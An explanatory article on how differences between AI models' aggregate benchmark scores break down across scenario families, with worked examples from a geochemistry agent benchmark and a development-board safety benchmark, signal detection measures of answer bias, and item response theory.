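# Why a few scenario families account for much of the difference between AI models on a benchmark

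## What is a scenario family, and what does an average over families hide?

A benchmark, or evaluation suite, is a fixed set of tasks that researchers give to AI models to measure and compare what the models can do. Evaluators often report a single figure for each model, the proportion of correct answers across the whole suite, according to *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in February 2026.

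This figure doesn't show that the tasks in most suites are written in groups, each built around a shared situation, template or skill. Two models can do equally well on most groups and very differently on a few, or they can differ by a modest amount on every group. Both patterns can produce the same pair of headline scores.

### Items and families

An item is the smallest unit of a suite, a single question or task that the evaluator scores on its own. A scenario family, or family, is a group of items that share a situation, template or skill. These terms vary between writers. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a network through which nine countries and the European Union develop common testing methods, calls an item a "test item" and lists "sample" and "example" as alternatives. It calls a set of tasks an "evaluation", where many other writers use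 "benchmark". "Task" causes the most confusion, since some authors use it for a single item and others for a whole family. Families are also called scenarios, categories, subjects and domains.

*τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025), for example, introduced a suite of customer service tasks in which the model under test plays a company's service agent and a second AI model plays the customer. The agent has a written company policy and software tools. It talks with the customer and reads or changes the company's records. Under the usual scoring, the agent solves an item if the records end up in the correct state, regardless of the steps it took.

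The suite has three families. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) describes the airline items as requests for things like a changed booking, a cancellation or an extra bag, and the retail items as requests for returns, exchanges and corrected orders. Telecom items involve plan changes and troubleshooting, and the customer has tools too, so the agent must guide the customer as well as act. *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) gives the sizes as 50 airline, 114 retail and 114 telecom items, 278 in all.

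An analyst could divide the items differently, for example by splitting retail into returns and exchanges, or by ignoring industry and grouping items by the number of steps they require. Some suites use a mechanical rule to define families. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (Zhang, Qomi and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 multiple-choice items built around a program that simulates water chemistry. For its analysis by scenario, it groups items whose problems have the same opening paragraph. This produces 21 families, which range in size from one item to 19.

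### Two ways to average

An aggregate score is the average that an evaluator reports for a model over the whole suite. It is commonly either item-weighted or family-weighted, which software manuals often call the micro-average and the macro-average. An item-weighted average counts every item equally, so a large family affects the score more than a small one. For a family-weighted average, the evaluator computes a score for each family and then takes the mean of those scores. Every family then counts equally, so an item in a small family affects the score more than an item in a large one.

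The item-weighted and family-weighted averages are the same when all families have the same number of items. Otherwise they can rank two models differently. Suppose, using invented figures, that on the customer-service suite Model A solves 10 more airline items than Model B, but 7 fewer retail items and 7 fewer telecom items. Model A solves 4 fewer of the 278 items overall, so it trails by 1.4 percentage points on the item-weighted average. By family, it leads by 20 points on airline and trails by about 6 on each of the other two, so it leads by 2.6 points on the family-weighted average.

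Both item-weighted and family-weighted averages are in use. *Groups & Benchmarks*, a manual page for the benchmark-running program lm-evaluation-harness, uses the example of MMLU, a test that covers 57 subjects. MMLU's score is item-weighted, so a subject with 200 questions has four times the influence of one with 50, but the program can also weight subjects equally. The UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Metrics* describes a similar option in Inspect, the institute's evaluation software. A function prints a score for each group and an overall score, which is the average over all items by default but can be the average over groups. *MAD-OPD* (2026), a paper on training language models, uses a family-weighted average for the customer-service suite, taking the mean of the three industry scores.

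Neither convention is correct in general. Item weighting makes a skill count in proportion to the number of items that happened to be written for it. In the water-chemistry suite, the largest family carries 9.5% of the item-weighted score and the smallest 0.5%, and there is no reason to think one is 19 times as important as the other. Family weighting gives each of them 4.8%, but then the single question in the smallest family moves the aggregate as much as all 19 questions in the largest. Readers need to know which weighting was used before they can break down an aggregate score.

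### Where the gap between two models comes from

The gap between two models' aggregate scores is exactly the sum of one part from each family. Suppose a suite has N items in k families, with nᵢ items in family i. Model A answers a fraction aᵢ of the items in family i correctly, and Model B answers a fraction bᵢ correctly.

Model A's total of correct answers is n₁a₁ + n₂a₂ + … + nₖaₖ. Dividing by N turns each count into a share of the items, w₁ = n₁/N and so on, and gives the item-weighted aggregate score w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ. The same steps give Model B's score. Subtracting one from the other, family by family, leaves

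A − B = w₁(a₁ − b₁) + w₂(a₂ − b₂) + … + wₖ(aₖ − bₖ)

where A and B are now the two aggregates. In words, the aggregate gap equals the sum over families of the family's share of items times the difference on that family. Each term in the sum is that family's gap contribution. For a family-weighted average the same equation holds with 1/k in place of every share.

This breakdown is arithmetic and requires no assumption about the models or how hard the items are. It covers only the items in the suite. NIST calls performance on those items benchmark accuracy and distinguishes it from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions that the suite is supposed to represent. An exact breakdown of the benchmark gap can still be a poor guide to the gap in generalized accuracy, particularly where a family has few items.

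A family needs both a fair share of the items and a sizeable difference in scores to contribute much to the gap. In the customer-service suite, a 20-point lead on airline adds only 3.6 points to the item-weighted aggregate, because airline holds 18% of the items, while the same lead on retail adds 8.2. Contributions can also be negative. In the invented comparison above, airline contributes +3.6 points and retail and telecom contribute −2.5 each, for a total of −1.4. When contributions have mixed signs, a statement such as "this family accounts for 80% of the gap" can mislead, because one family's contribution can be larger than the entire gap.

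### Two suites with the same averages

A made-up example shows how much an average over families leaves out. Two suites each have ten families of 100 items. In the lopsided suite, Models A and B both score 98% on eight of the families, but on each of the other two, Model A scores 90% and Model B scores 40%. In the even suite, Model A leads by 10 points in every family. The table gives the scores in percent and each family's contribution to the gap in percentage points.

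| Family | Lopsided: A | Lopsided: B | Contribution | Even: A | Even: B | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 98 | 0 | 99 | 89 | 1 |
| 2 | 98 | 98 | 0 | 98 | 88 | 1 |
| 3 | 98 | 98 | 0 | 98 | 88 | 1 |
| 4 | 98 | 98 | 0 | 97 | 87 | 1 |
| 5 | 98 | 98 | 0 | 97 | 87 | 1 |
| 6 | 98 | 98 | 0 | 96 | 86 | 1 |
| 7 | 98 | 98 | 0 | 96 | 86 | 1 |
| 8 | 98 | 98 | 0 | 95 | 85 | 1 |
| 9 | 90 | 40 | 5 | 94 | 84 | 1 |
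| 10 | 90 | 40 | 5 | 94 | 84 | 1 |
| Whole suite | 96.4 | 86.4 | 10 | 96.4 | 86.4 | 10 |

Model A gets 964 of the 1,000 items right on either suite, and Model B gets 864. Their averages, 96.4% and 86.4%, therefore don't show which suite they took. Weighting by family instead of by item would give the same averages, because the families are all the same size. But the whole 10-point gap on the lopsided suite comes from families 9 and 10, which make up a fifth of the test, while each family on the even suite contributes a tenth of the gap.

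Deleting families also affects the gap differently in the two suites. Without families 9 and 10, both models score 98% on the lopsided suite and the gap vanishes. Deleting the same two families from the even suite leaves scores of 97% and 87%, still 10 points apart. Adding eight families on which both models score 98% to the original lopsided suite shrinks its gap from 10 points to 5.6, although neither model has changed and Model B still fails 60% of the items in families 9 and 10. The size of a lopsided gap therefore depends heavily on how many easy families the suite includes.

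The apparent size and spread of the differences also depend on how finely the analyst divides the items. Suppose someone merges the ten families of the lopsided suite into five pairs, and families 9 and 10 land in different pairs. In each of those two pairs, one model then scores 94% and the other 69%. The 50-point differences have become 25-point differences, and they now appear to cover two fifths of the test. A family score is itself an average, so it can also hide differences between models. Two models that both score 60% on a family of 100 items may have solved the same 60, or they may have only 20 solved items in common.

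### Labels that depend on the models compared

A family's spread is the best model's score on it minus the worst model's, in percentage points. With two models, the spread is the absolute difference between their scores.

A saturated family is one on which the compared models all score too close to the top to be told apart. A floor family is one on which nearly all of them fail. A discriminative family is one on which their scores differ by more than chance explains. Chance matters because small families easily produce large spreads. If a family has a single item and each model gets one attempt, the spread can only be 0 or 100. Models can also tie somewhere in the middle, say at 60% each. Such a family contributes nothing to the gap between them, but it still has room to separate better models later.

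Saturated families, where every model succeeds, and floor families, where every model fails, are equally useless for ranking models. Keren and colleagues make the same point about whole benchmarks, which quickly saturate if every task is too easy and cannot rank models if every task is too hard. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat "hard" and "discriminative" as separate categories, since every model may fail a hard family, while a family that the best models handle easily may separate them sharply from the rest.

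All of these labels describe a family relative to a particular set of models. NAAIMES calls an evaluation saturated when performance on it no longer usefully separates "highly-scoring models", so a saturated evaluation may still separate weaker ones. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) turns the idea into a numerical index and requires any measure of saturation to refer to the top-performing models at a given time. It calls a benchmark saturated only if their scores are also near the highest that the benchmark seems to allow, because top models can bunch together at a low score without having solved the task.

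To see how the labels change, suppose an evaluator also tests two older models, C and D, and two newer ones, E and F, on the lopsided suite.

| Models compared | Families 1 to 8 | Families 9 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| C and D (older) | 60% and 35%: discriminative | 5% and 4%: floor |
| A and B | 98% and 98%: saturated | 90% and 40%: discriminative |
| E and F (newer) | 98% and 98%: saturated | 98% and 98%: saturated |

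Every row uses the same items. The aggregate gap between the older models is 20.2 points, and 20 of those points come from families 1 to 8, which contribute nothing to the gap between A and B. Families 9 and 10 account for that entire gap, but both older models score near the floor on them, and they don't separate E from F.

Spread depends on which models are compared, because adding a model can widen a family's spread or leave it unchanged, but never narrow it. Across all six models, the spread on families 1 to 8 is 63 points, although A, B, E and F all have the same score there. Including one weak model can therefore make a family seem to separate models well when it no longer separates any that a buyer would consider.

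## How much of a score gap comes from a few families?

A score gap can be broken down by family using only the size of each family and each model's score on it. Two benchmarks from 2026 include both, and their percentages convert back into whole numbers of questions, so a reader can check the arithmetic. In the first, a test of scientific tool use, the gap is spread across the whole test. In the second, a test of judgements about electrical safety, one family with a fifth of the items accounts for more than half of the gap, largely because of how the weaker model guesses.

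### A geochemistry test with 21 families

PHREEQC-MCQ-200, the water-chemistry suite described earlier, appeared in July 2026. Each question describes a chemical system, such as a mineral dissolving in water of a given composition, and asks for a quantity that the simulator PHREEQC would compute, such as the pH after a certain step. Of the four options, the wrong ones typically differ from the right one only in the last printed digit, so a good estimate isn't enough to choose between them. The 21 families are called scenarios and numbered S01 to S21.

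The model works as an agent that writes an input file, runs the simulator, reads the output and records a letter, all within 24 steps. Some of the simulator's reports run to hundreds of thousands of characters. In the condition that the developers break down by scenario, the agent gets a table of contents with line numbers instead of the report itself, and has to choose which parts to open.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 84.0% in this condition, Claude Opus 4.6 83.5%, GPT-5.4 72.5%, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 54.0% each. No model scored above 43% without the simulator, and always picking the most common letter would score 31.5%.

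A sixth agent, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, scored 23.5%, but seldom because it got the chemistry wrong. It ran out of steps without answering on 117 questions and gave an unreadable answer on 32. Of its 50 readable answers, 47 were right. When it received the simulator's report directly, the agent opened a median of two files per question instead of nine, ran out of steps half as often and doubled its score to 47.0%. The developers left it out of their breakdown by scenario. Including it would have widened many of the spreads for a reason largely unrelated to how hard the scenarios are.

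The developers conclude that roughly four scenarios, S04, S17, S18 and S21, account for most of the accuracy gap between models. They sort the scenarios into three types. Scenarios that are easy for every agent, such as S11, S16 and S20, have a high average and a fairly small spread. Scenarios that are hard for every agent, such as S02, S03 and S05, have a low average, and no agent scored above 70% on any of these three. Discriminative scenarios have a large spread: 80 points on S18, 70 on S21, and 60 on each of S04, S09, S10 and S12. S14 has a spread of 100 points, but the developers set it aside because it contains only one question. They also highlight S17, which has a smaller spread of 47 points but almost twice as many questions as any other scenario.

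### Do four scenarios drive most of the gap?

The next table converts the published percentages into numbers of correct answers for Opus, the stronger Claude model in the developers' clearest example, and for the two weakest agents. The last column gives the spread across all five agents.

| Scenario | Items | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.1 | Opus minus GPT-5.2 | Opus minus GPT-5.1 | Spread (points) |
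|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S01 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 37.5 |
| S02 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 37.5 |
| S03 | 10 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 40.0 |
| **S04** | 10 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 60.0 |
| S05 | 10 | 5 | 7 | 5 | −2 | 0 | 20.0 |
| S06 | 10 | 9 | 5 | 10 | 4 | −1 | 50.0 |
| S07 | 10 | 7 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 40.0 |
| S08 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 40.0 |
| S09 | 10 | 10 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 60.0 |
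| S10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 60.0 |
| S11 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 11.1 |
| S12 | 10 | 7 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 60.0 |
| S13 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 44.4 |
| S14 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100.0 |
| S15 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 33.3 |
| S16 | 9 | 9 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 33.3 |
| **S17** | 19 | 17 | 10 | 9 | 7 | 8 | 47.4 |
| **S18** | 10 | 10 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 80.0 |
| S19 | 9 | 9 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 55.6 |
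| S20 | 9 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 33.3 |
| **S21** | 10 | 10 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 70.0 |
| All | 200 | 169 | 107 | 108 | 62 | 61 | |

These totals differ slightly from the headline scores because the breakdown predates a rerun. The table of contents had come out empty for very long reports, so the developers reran the affected questions. Opus then had 167 correct answers and GPT-5.2 had 108, which makes both headline gaps 59 questions. Judging by the question numbers the developers list, all the changes are in S01, S02, S03 and S17.

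Opus answers 61 more questions correctly than GPT-5.1. The four scenarios make up 24.5% of the test and account for 2 + 8 + 7 + 7 = 24 of those questions, or 39% of the gap, which is still well under half. Against GPT-5.2, they account for 0 + 7 + 8 + 1 = 16 of 62, or 26%, about what we would expect from a random quarter of the test.

Deleting the four scenarios would reduce Opus's lead over GPT-5.1 from 30.5 percentage points to 24.5, and its lead over GPT-5.2 only from 31.0 to 30.5. In the invented lopsided suite above, by contrast, deleting two families removed the entire gap.

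No set of four scenarios, including the developers' four, accounts for half of the gap between Opus and GPT-5.1. The largest contributions come from S17 (8 questions), S18 and S21 (7 each) and S10 (6), which together make up 28 of the 61 questions in the gap. Adding a fifth scenario, either S09 or S19, brings the total to 33, or 54%. Against GPT-5.2, it takes six scenarios to reach half. If Opus led by the same margin in every scenario, it would take ten. The gap is therefore uneven, but some unevenness would arise by chance alone, because in most scenarios each agent answered only about ten questions, once each.

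The developers' claim is about models in general, so it should be tested on more than two pairs. Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 all scored well above GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1, which gives six pairs of a stronger and a weaker agent.

| Comparison | Gap in questions | From S04, S17, S18 and S21 | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.1 | 37 | 20 | 54% |
| Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 | 61 | 24 | 39% |
| Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 | 63 | 23 | 37% |
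| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 | 38 | 12 | 32% |
| Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 | 62 | 16 | 26% |
| Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 | 64 | 15 | 23% |
| All six | 325 | 110 | 34% |

The four scenarios account for most of the gap in only one of the six comparisons. Across all six, they make up a quarter of the test and account for a third of the gap. Much of the variation between rows comes from S21, where GPT-5.1 got 3 of 10 questions right and GPT-5.2 got 9. As a result, S21 contributes a lot to the gap in comparisons with one of these models and very little in comparisons with the other.

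The developers' claim that S05, S11 and S15 contribute almost nothing is better supported. Those three families hold 28 questions, 14% of the test, but account for only 1 question of Opus's 61-question lead over GPT-5.1 and 2 of its 62-question lead over GPT-5.2. A family's type (easy, hard or discriminative) is a poor guide to how much it adds to these leads. S16 is listed as easy and S02 as hard, yet each adds 3 questions to both leads. S04 is listed as discriminative but adds 2 questions to the lead over GPT-5.1 and none to the lead over GPT-5.2.

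### Why large spreads make a gap look more concentrated

Ranking families by spread can mislead, because an aggregate gap compares the same two models in every family, while a spread compares whichever models did best and worst in that family. S04 has a spread of 60 points because Sonnet and GPT-5.4 got all 10 questions right and GPT-5.1 got 4. But Opus got only 6, so S04 adds little to Opus's lead over any other model.

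The difference between two agents on a family can equal the spread but never exceed it. Converted into questions, the spreads of the four scenarios are 6, 9, 8 and 7, or 30 in total. The four scenarios account for 24 questions of Opus's 61-question lead over GPT-5.1, less than the 30, or about half, that their spreads would suggest. They account for 16 questions of its lead over GPT-5.2. The spreads of all 21 scenarios add up to 93 questions, but no two of the five agents are more than 64 apart. Part of the excess arises because an agent's losses on some scenarios cancel its gains on others, while spreads are never negative. For example, GPT-5.1 beat Opus on S06, and GPT-5.2 beat Opus on S05. Opus and Sonnet are 6 questions apart on S18 but only 2 apart overall.

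A ranking by spread also draws attention away from the scenarios lower on the list. S18 has an 80-point spread but holds only 5% of the questions. Opus leads GPT-5.1 by an average of 24.5 points even on the 17 scenarios outside the four, for a total of 37 questions.

Because the families are so small, a 30-point gap almost has to be spread across many of them. The four scenarios have 49 questions in total. To account for half of Opus's lead over GPT-5.1, they would have to contribute 31 questions to it, which requires an average lead of 63 points on those scenarios. If two models are only 3 points apart, a single ten-question scenario can account for the whole difference. A few families can therefore explain a small gap much more easily than a large one.

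Under family weighting, which counts every scenario equally, Opus leads GPT-5.1 by 32.7 points. The largest contributor is S14, the scenario with one question. Opus got it right and GPT-5.1 got it wrong, which adds 4.8 points, or 15% of the gap. The developers' four scenarios account for 29% of the gap.

*Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (Zhang, Chundur and colleagues, 2026) later re-ran all 200 questions in the simulator and discarded 42 as defective, including numbers 163 to 172. If the numbering follows the order of the scenarios, as their sizes suggest, those ten questions are all of S18, the scenario with the widest spread among those with more than one question. On the remaining 158 questions, Opus scored 87.3% and both GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 scored 57.0%. The gap is still about 30 points, nearly the same as the 29.5 points in the original headline scores. If S18 were one of a few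 scenarios that accounted for most of the gap, removing it should have noticeably narrowed the gap.

The gap looks more concentrated when counted by question instead of by family. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (Pall, 2026) tested twelve models on 406 questions about Indian financial regulation and counted how many pairs of models each question separates. On 148 questions, 36.5% of the test, all twelve models were right or all were wrong, so those questions separate no pairs. A band of 134 highly discriminating questions, 33% of the test, accounts for most of the separation. The four geochemistry scenarios make up a quarter of their test and account for only a third of the gap over the six comparisons. The finance test isn't necessarily the more lopsided of the two, because Pall sorted single questions by how well they had separated these same models. A single question either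 separates two models completely or not at all, while a family averages over several questions, which evens out the extremes.

### A hardware safety test with six families

The second benchmark asks whether it is safe to do something to a development board, the kind of small bare circuit board on which hobbyists and engineers build prototypes. Yang, Wang and Liu (2026), in *BoardSafety*, took 490 rules from 30 manufacturers' documents and wrote 298 items from them. Each item names a board and a proposed operation, and the model has to answer "safe", "unsafe" or "insufficient info". Connecting a 9-volt supply to a certain pin is safe on the Arduino Due, which accepts 6 to 16 volts there, and unsafe on the Arduino MKR WiFi 1010, which accepts at most 5.5. (The paper calls a single item a scenario and a group of them a scenario family.)

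There are six families:

- Violation items break a documented limit or use a forbidden configuration, so the right answer is always "unsafe".
- In-spec items stay well within a limit, and documented-safe items describe something the manufacturer expressly allows. The right answer to both is always "safe".
- Board-swap items come in pairs that describe the same operation on two boards, safe on one and unsafe on the other.
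- Boundary items also come in pairs, with a value at 95% of the limit in one and at 105% in the other.
- Underspecified items leave out a quantity that the model would need, so the right answer is "insufficient info".

Yang and colleagues tested six small open-weight models, ranging from 0.6 to 12 billion parameters. The models come in three pairs, each with a larger and a smaller model from one developer. The researchers ran every item with and without the board's rules in the prompt, and with and without an instruction to reason in four set steps. They published scores by scenario family for the condition with both the rules and the steps. In that condition, Gemma-3-12B scored 69.1%, the best result in the study, and Gemma-3-1B scored 46.3%. A program that always answers "unsafe" would score 48.3%.

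The table shows how many questions each Gemma model answered correctly, and the larger model's lead over the smaller one in all three pairs. The Llama pair is Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, and the Qwen pair is Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B.

| Family | Items | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-1B | Gemma lead | Llama lead | Qwen lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-spec | 58 | 50 | 12 | 38 | 17 | 23 |
| Documented-safe | 24 | 16 | 4 | 12 | 7 | 13 |
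| Violation | 113 | 87 | 91 | −4 | −14 | −5 |
| Board swap | 32 | 26 | 17 | 9 | −2 | 5 |
| Boundary | 30 | 19 | 14 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Underspecified | 41 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| All | 298 | 206 | 138 | 68 | 11 | 45 |

In-spec items make up 19.5% of the test but account for 38 of the 68 items separating the Gemma models, or 56% of the gap. In-spec and documented-safe items together make up 27.5% of the test and account for 50 of the 68, or 74% of the gap. Without those two families, the gap would shrink from 22.8 points to 8.3. The gap is far more concentrated than any in the geochemistry comparisons between Opus and the weaker agents.

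Violation items are the largest family, at 38% of the test. The smaller Gemma model does slightly better on them, as do the smaller models in the other two pairs, which narrows the larger models' leads. Percentages are awkward to interpret when some families widen the gap and others narrow it. For example, Llama-3.1-8B leads by only 11 items overall but by 17 on the in-spec family, so that family accounts for 155% of the gap.

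Underspecified items are close to a floor family. No model gets more than 19.5% of them right, and two get none. Of the 27 items that all six models miss, 26 are underspecified. "Insufficient info" is the right answer to 14% of all items, but each model chooses it on at most 4% and nearly always answers "safe" or "unsafe" instead.

### How far does a habit of answering "unsafe" explain the pattern?

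Gemma-3-1B scores 80.5% on violations and 20.7% on in-spec items. It may recognise danger well and safety badly, or it may answer "unsafe" about four times in five whatever the item describes. If the second explanation is right, its scores should be close to those of a program that ignores the item and answers "unsafe" at random 80% of the time and "safe" otherwise. On average, that program would get 80% of violations right, 20% of in-spec and documented-safe items, half of each kind of paired item, and no underspecified items.

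Gemma-3-1B got 138 items right in total, and this random answerer would get 137.8 on average. The model got 91 violation items right against an average of 90.4 for the random answerer, 12 in-spec items against 11.6, and 4 documented-safe items against 4.8. On the paired items it got 17 and 14, against 16 and 15. Neither gets any underspecified items right.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, offers a way to separate the ability to tell two things apart from a general lean towards one answer. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, apply it to models that refuse or accept requests. Here, let H be the hit rate, the proportion of unsafe items that a model calls unsafe, and FA the false-alarm rate, the proportion of safe items that it calls unsafe. Then

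d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

where z converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.8) is about 0.84. The first quantity, d′, measures how well the model tells unsafe from safe, and is 0 for a model that can't. The second, c, measures its lean. A negative c means a readiness to answer "unsafe".

The 113 violation items give each model's H, and the 82 in-spec and documented-safe items give its FA, provided every wrong answer on those 82 was "unsafe".

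| Model | "Unsafe" on 113 violations | "Unsafe" on 82 safe items | d′ | c | Correct, of 298 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 91 | 66 | 0.00 | −0.86 | 138 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95 | 60 | 0.38 | −0.81 | 147 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 80 | 46 | 0.39 | −0.35 | 151 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81 | 36 | 0.73 | −0.21 | 158 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75 | 10 | 1.59 | 0.37 | 196 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 87 | 16 | 1.60 | 0.06 | 206 |

Some of the wrong answers on safe items may have been "insufficient info", but these models give that answer too rarely to matter much. Even if Gemma-3-1B had given it on 12 of the safe items, the most possible under the published rates, its d′ would rise only to 0.45.

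On this evidence, Gemma-3-1B can't tell safe operations from unsafe ones at all, and it leans heavily towards "unsafe". Gemma-3-12B can tell them apart and leans neither way. It gets both halves right in 11 of the 16 board-swap pairs, which it couldn't do by always giving the same verdict. It is much weaker near a limit, where it gets both halves right in 4 of the 15 boundary pairs. In the other 11 it gets exactly one half right, as it would by giving both halves the same verdict.

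The smaller model's lean toward one answer can't account for the size of the gap. A random answerer that says "unsafe" a fraction q of the time would get 113 + 31q items right on average, which is between 113 and 144 for any q. Gemma-3-12B gets 206. However, the lean does determine which families the gap appears in. The next table compares Gemma-3-12B with Gemma-3-1B and with three random answerers, none of which can judge safety.

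| Family | Lead over Gemma-3-1B | Over 80% "unsafe" | Over 50% "unsafe" | Over 20% "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-spec | 38 | 38.4 | 21.0 | 3.6 |
| Documented-safe | 12 | 11.2 | 4.0 | −3.2 |
| Violation | −4 | −3.4 | 30.5 | 64.4 |
| Board swap | 9 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Boundary | 5 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Underspecified | 8 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| All | 68 | 68.2 | 77.5 | 86.8 |

If the weak model answered "unsafe" a fifth of the time instead of four fifths, violations would account for 74% of the gap and in-spec items for 4%. An analyst would then report that the stronger model's advantage lay in spotting danger, even though neither model's ability to judge safety had changed. It is therefore misleading to say that Gemma-3-12B is more capable on in-spec items, because the weak model loses points there through its habit of answering "unsafe".

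Real models show the same effect. Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-12B have nearly the same d′, but Qwen3-4B is less ready to say "unsafe". Gemma-3-12B gets 10 more items right overall, with 12 more on violations and 6 fewer on in-spec and documented-safe items together. The violation family now drives the gap, instead of the in-spec family, because the comparison model has a different lean. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a starker case from a benchmark that tests whether a model knows when to call a software tool. Averaged over the items that need a tool and the items that don't, gemma-2-9b scored 65% and Phi-3.5-mini scored 64%. Gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it on most items, including many where it shouldn't have. Their averages were close because large differences in the two families nearly cancelled out.

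A model's lean can also change with its instructions. Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 models a range of system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a user's request, and measured how often they refused harmful and harmless requests. The type of prompt had a much larger effect on c than on d′. All 13 models refused more readily under prompts that stressed refusing than under prompts that stressed answering, though the three strongest models were tested on only 28 to 30 requests each.

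The BoardSafety results shift in the same direction. With neither the rules nor the reasoning steps, the six models on average called 66.3% of unsafe operations safe and 35.4% of safe operations unsafe. With both, they called 24.7% of unsafe operations safe and 48.2% of safe operations unsafe. The breakdown by family comes entirely from the condition with both, in which a weak model is most likely to lose its points on safe items.

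## Why do some families separate models while others do not?

Two models can differ in ability by the same amount in every family of a test and still score alike on most of them. Whether a family's scores show the difference depends on how hard its items are for those two models, how closely success on them follows ability, and how many steps each item takes. Some families also require an ability that the rest of the test barely measures. On others, the scores partly reflect a model's answering habits or the software it works through.

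### Difficulty relative to the models tested

Item response theory (IRT), which test designers developed for human examinations, places models and items on a single scale. From the pattern of right and wrong answers, it estimates an ability for each model, and a difficulty and a discrimination for each item. In its two-parameter form, the probability P that a model answers an item correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

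Here θ (theta) is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty on the same scale, and exp is the exponential function. The discrimination, a, sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. Ability has no natural unit, so analysts choose one, often by setting the tested models' average ability to 0 and its standard deviation to 1.

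Suppose every item has a = 1.5, Model A has an ability of 2, and Model B has an ability of 1. Only the difficulty changes from row to row in this table.

| Difficulty b | Model A (θ = 2) | Model B (θ = 1) | Gap (points) | Information at θ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 99.8% | 98.9% | 0.9 | 0.012 |
| 0 | 95.3% | 81.8% | 13.5 | 0.194 |
| 1.5 | 67.9% | 32.1% | 35.8 | 0.563 |
| 3 | 18.2% | 4.7% | 13.5 | 0.194 |
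| 5 | 1.1% | 0.2% | 0.9 | 0.012 |

The difference in ability is the same in every row, but it produces a gap of about 36 points in the middle and about 1 point at either end. An evaluator who saw only the families at b = −2 and b = 5 would conclude that the models were nearly equal.

The last column shows how much a single item contributes to measuring ability, a quantity that statisticians call information:

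I = a²P(1 − P)

The formula compares signal, the slope of the curve, with noise, the variance of one right-or-wrong answer. The slope, aP(1 − P), is how fast the chance of success changes as ability changes, and the variance is P(1 − P). Squaring the slope and dividing by the variance gives a²P(1 − P), which is largest when P is 50%. The precision of the whole test is the sum of the information from all its items, and the standard error of an ability estimate is one divided by the square root of that sum. For a model midway between A and B, about 48 items at b = −2 provide as much information as one item at b = 1.5.

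Which items best separate models depends on the models' abilities. For two weaker models with abilities of −2.5 and −1.5, the items at b = −2 would produce the 36-point gap, and the items at b = 1.5 would separate them by less than a point. This is why, as models improve, the same family can go from one that nearly all models fail, to one that separates them, to one that nearly all pass.

The formula also offers a rough check on whether difficulty alone explains why one family has a wider gap than another. The odds of success, P/(1 − P), equal exp(a(θ − b)). Dividing one model's odds by another's cancels b, so the ratio should be about the same on two families that differ only in difficulty. In the table above, Model A's odds are 4.5 times Model B's in every row.

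A pair of tests in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) fails this check. On MATH 500, an older mathematics benchmark, GPT-4.1 scores 87.6%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 91.0% and DeepSeek 3.1 91.5%, a spread of 3.9 points. The other test is a proof-writing task from ProofGrid, the paper's suite in which models write, check and complete logical proofs that a program can verify. On that task, the same three models score 35%, 94% and 49%, a spread of 59 points.

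Models score near the maximum on MATH 500, which compresses the differences between their scores. Comparing odds of success instead roughly corrects for this, yet Gemini's odds are only 1.4 times GPT-4.1's on MATH 500, compared with 29 times on the proof task. The correction is inexact because mixing easy and hard items in one family shrinks the ratio somewhat, as do errors in the answer key. Even so, a difference this large suggests that the proof task also has higher discrimination, or that it measures something MATH 500 doesn't.

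### Hard families that separate models weakly

Discrimination matters as much as difficulty. At a difficulty of 1.5, Models A and B are 12 points apart on an item with discrimination a = 0.5, 36 points apart with a = 1.5, and 64 points apart with a = 3. A family whose items have low discrimination will separate models poorly even if its difficulty suits the models.

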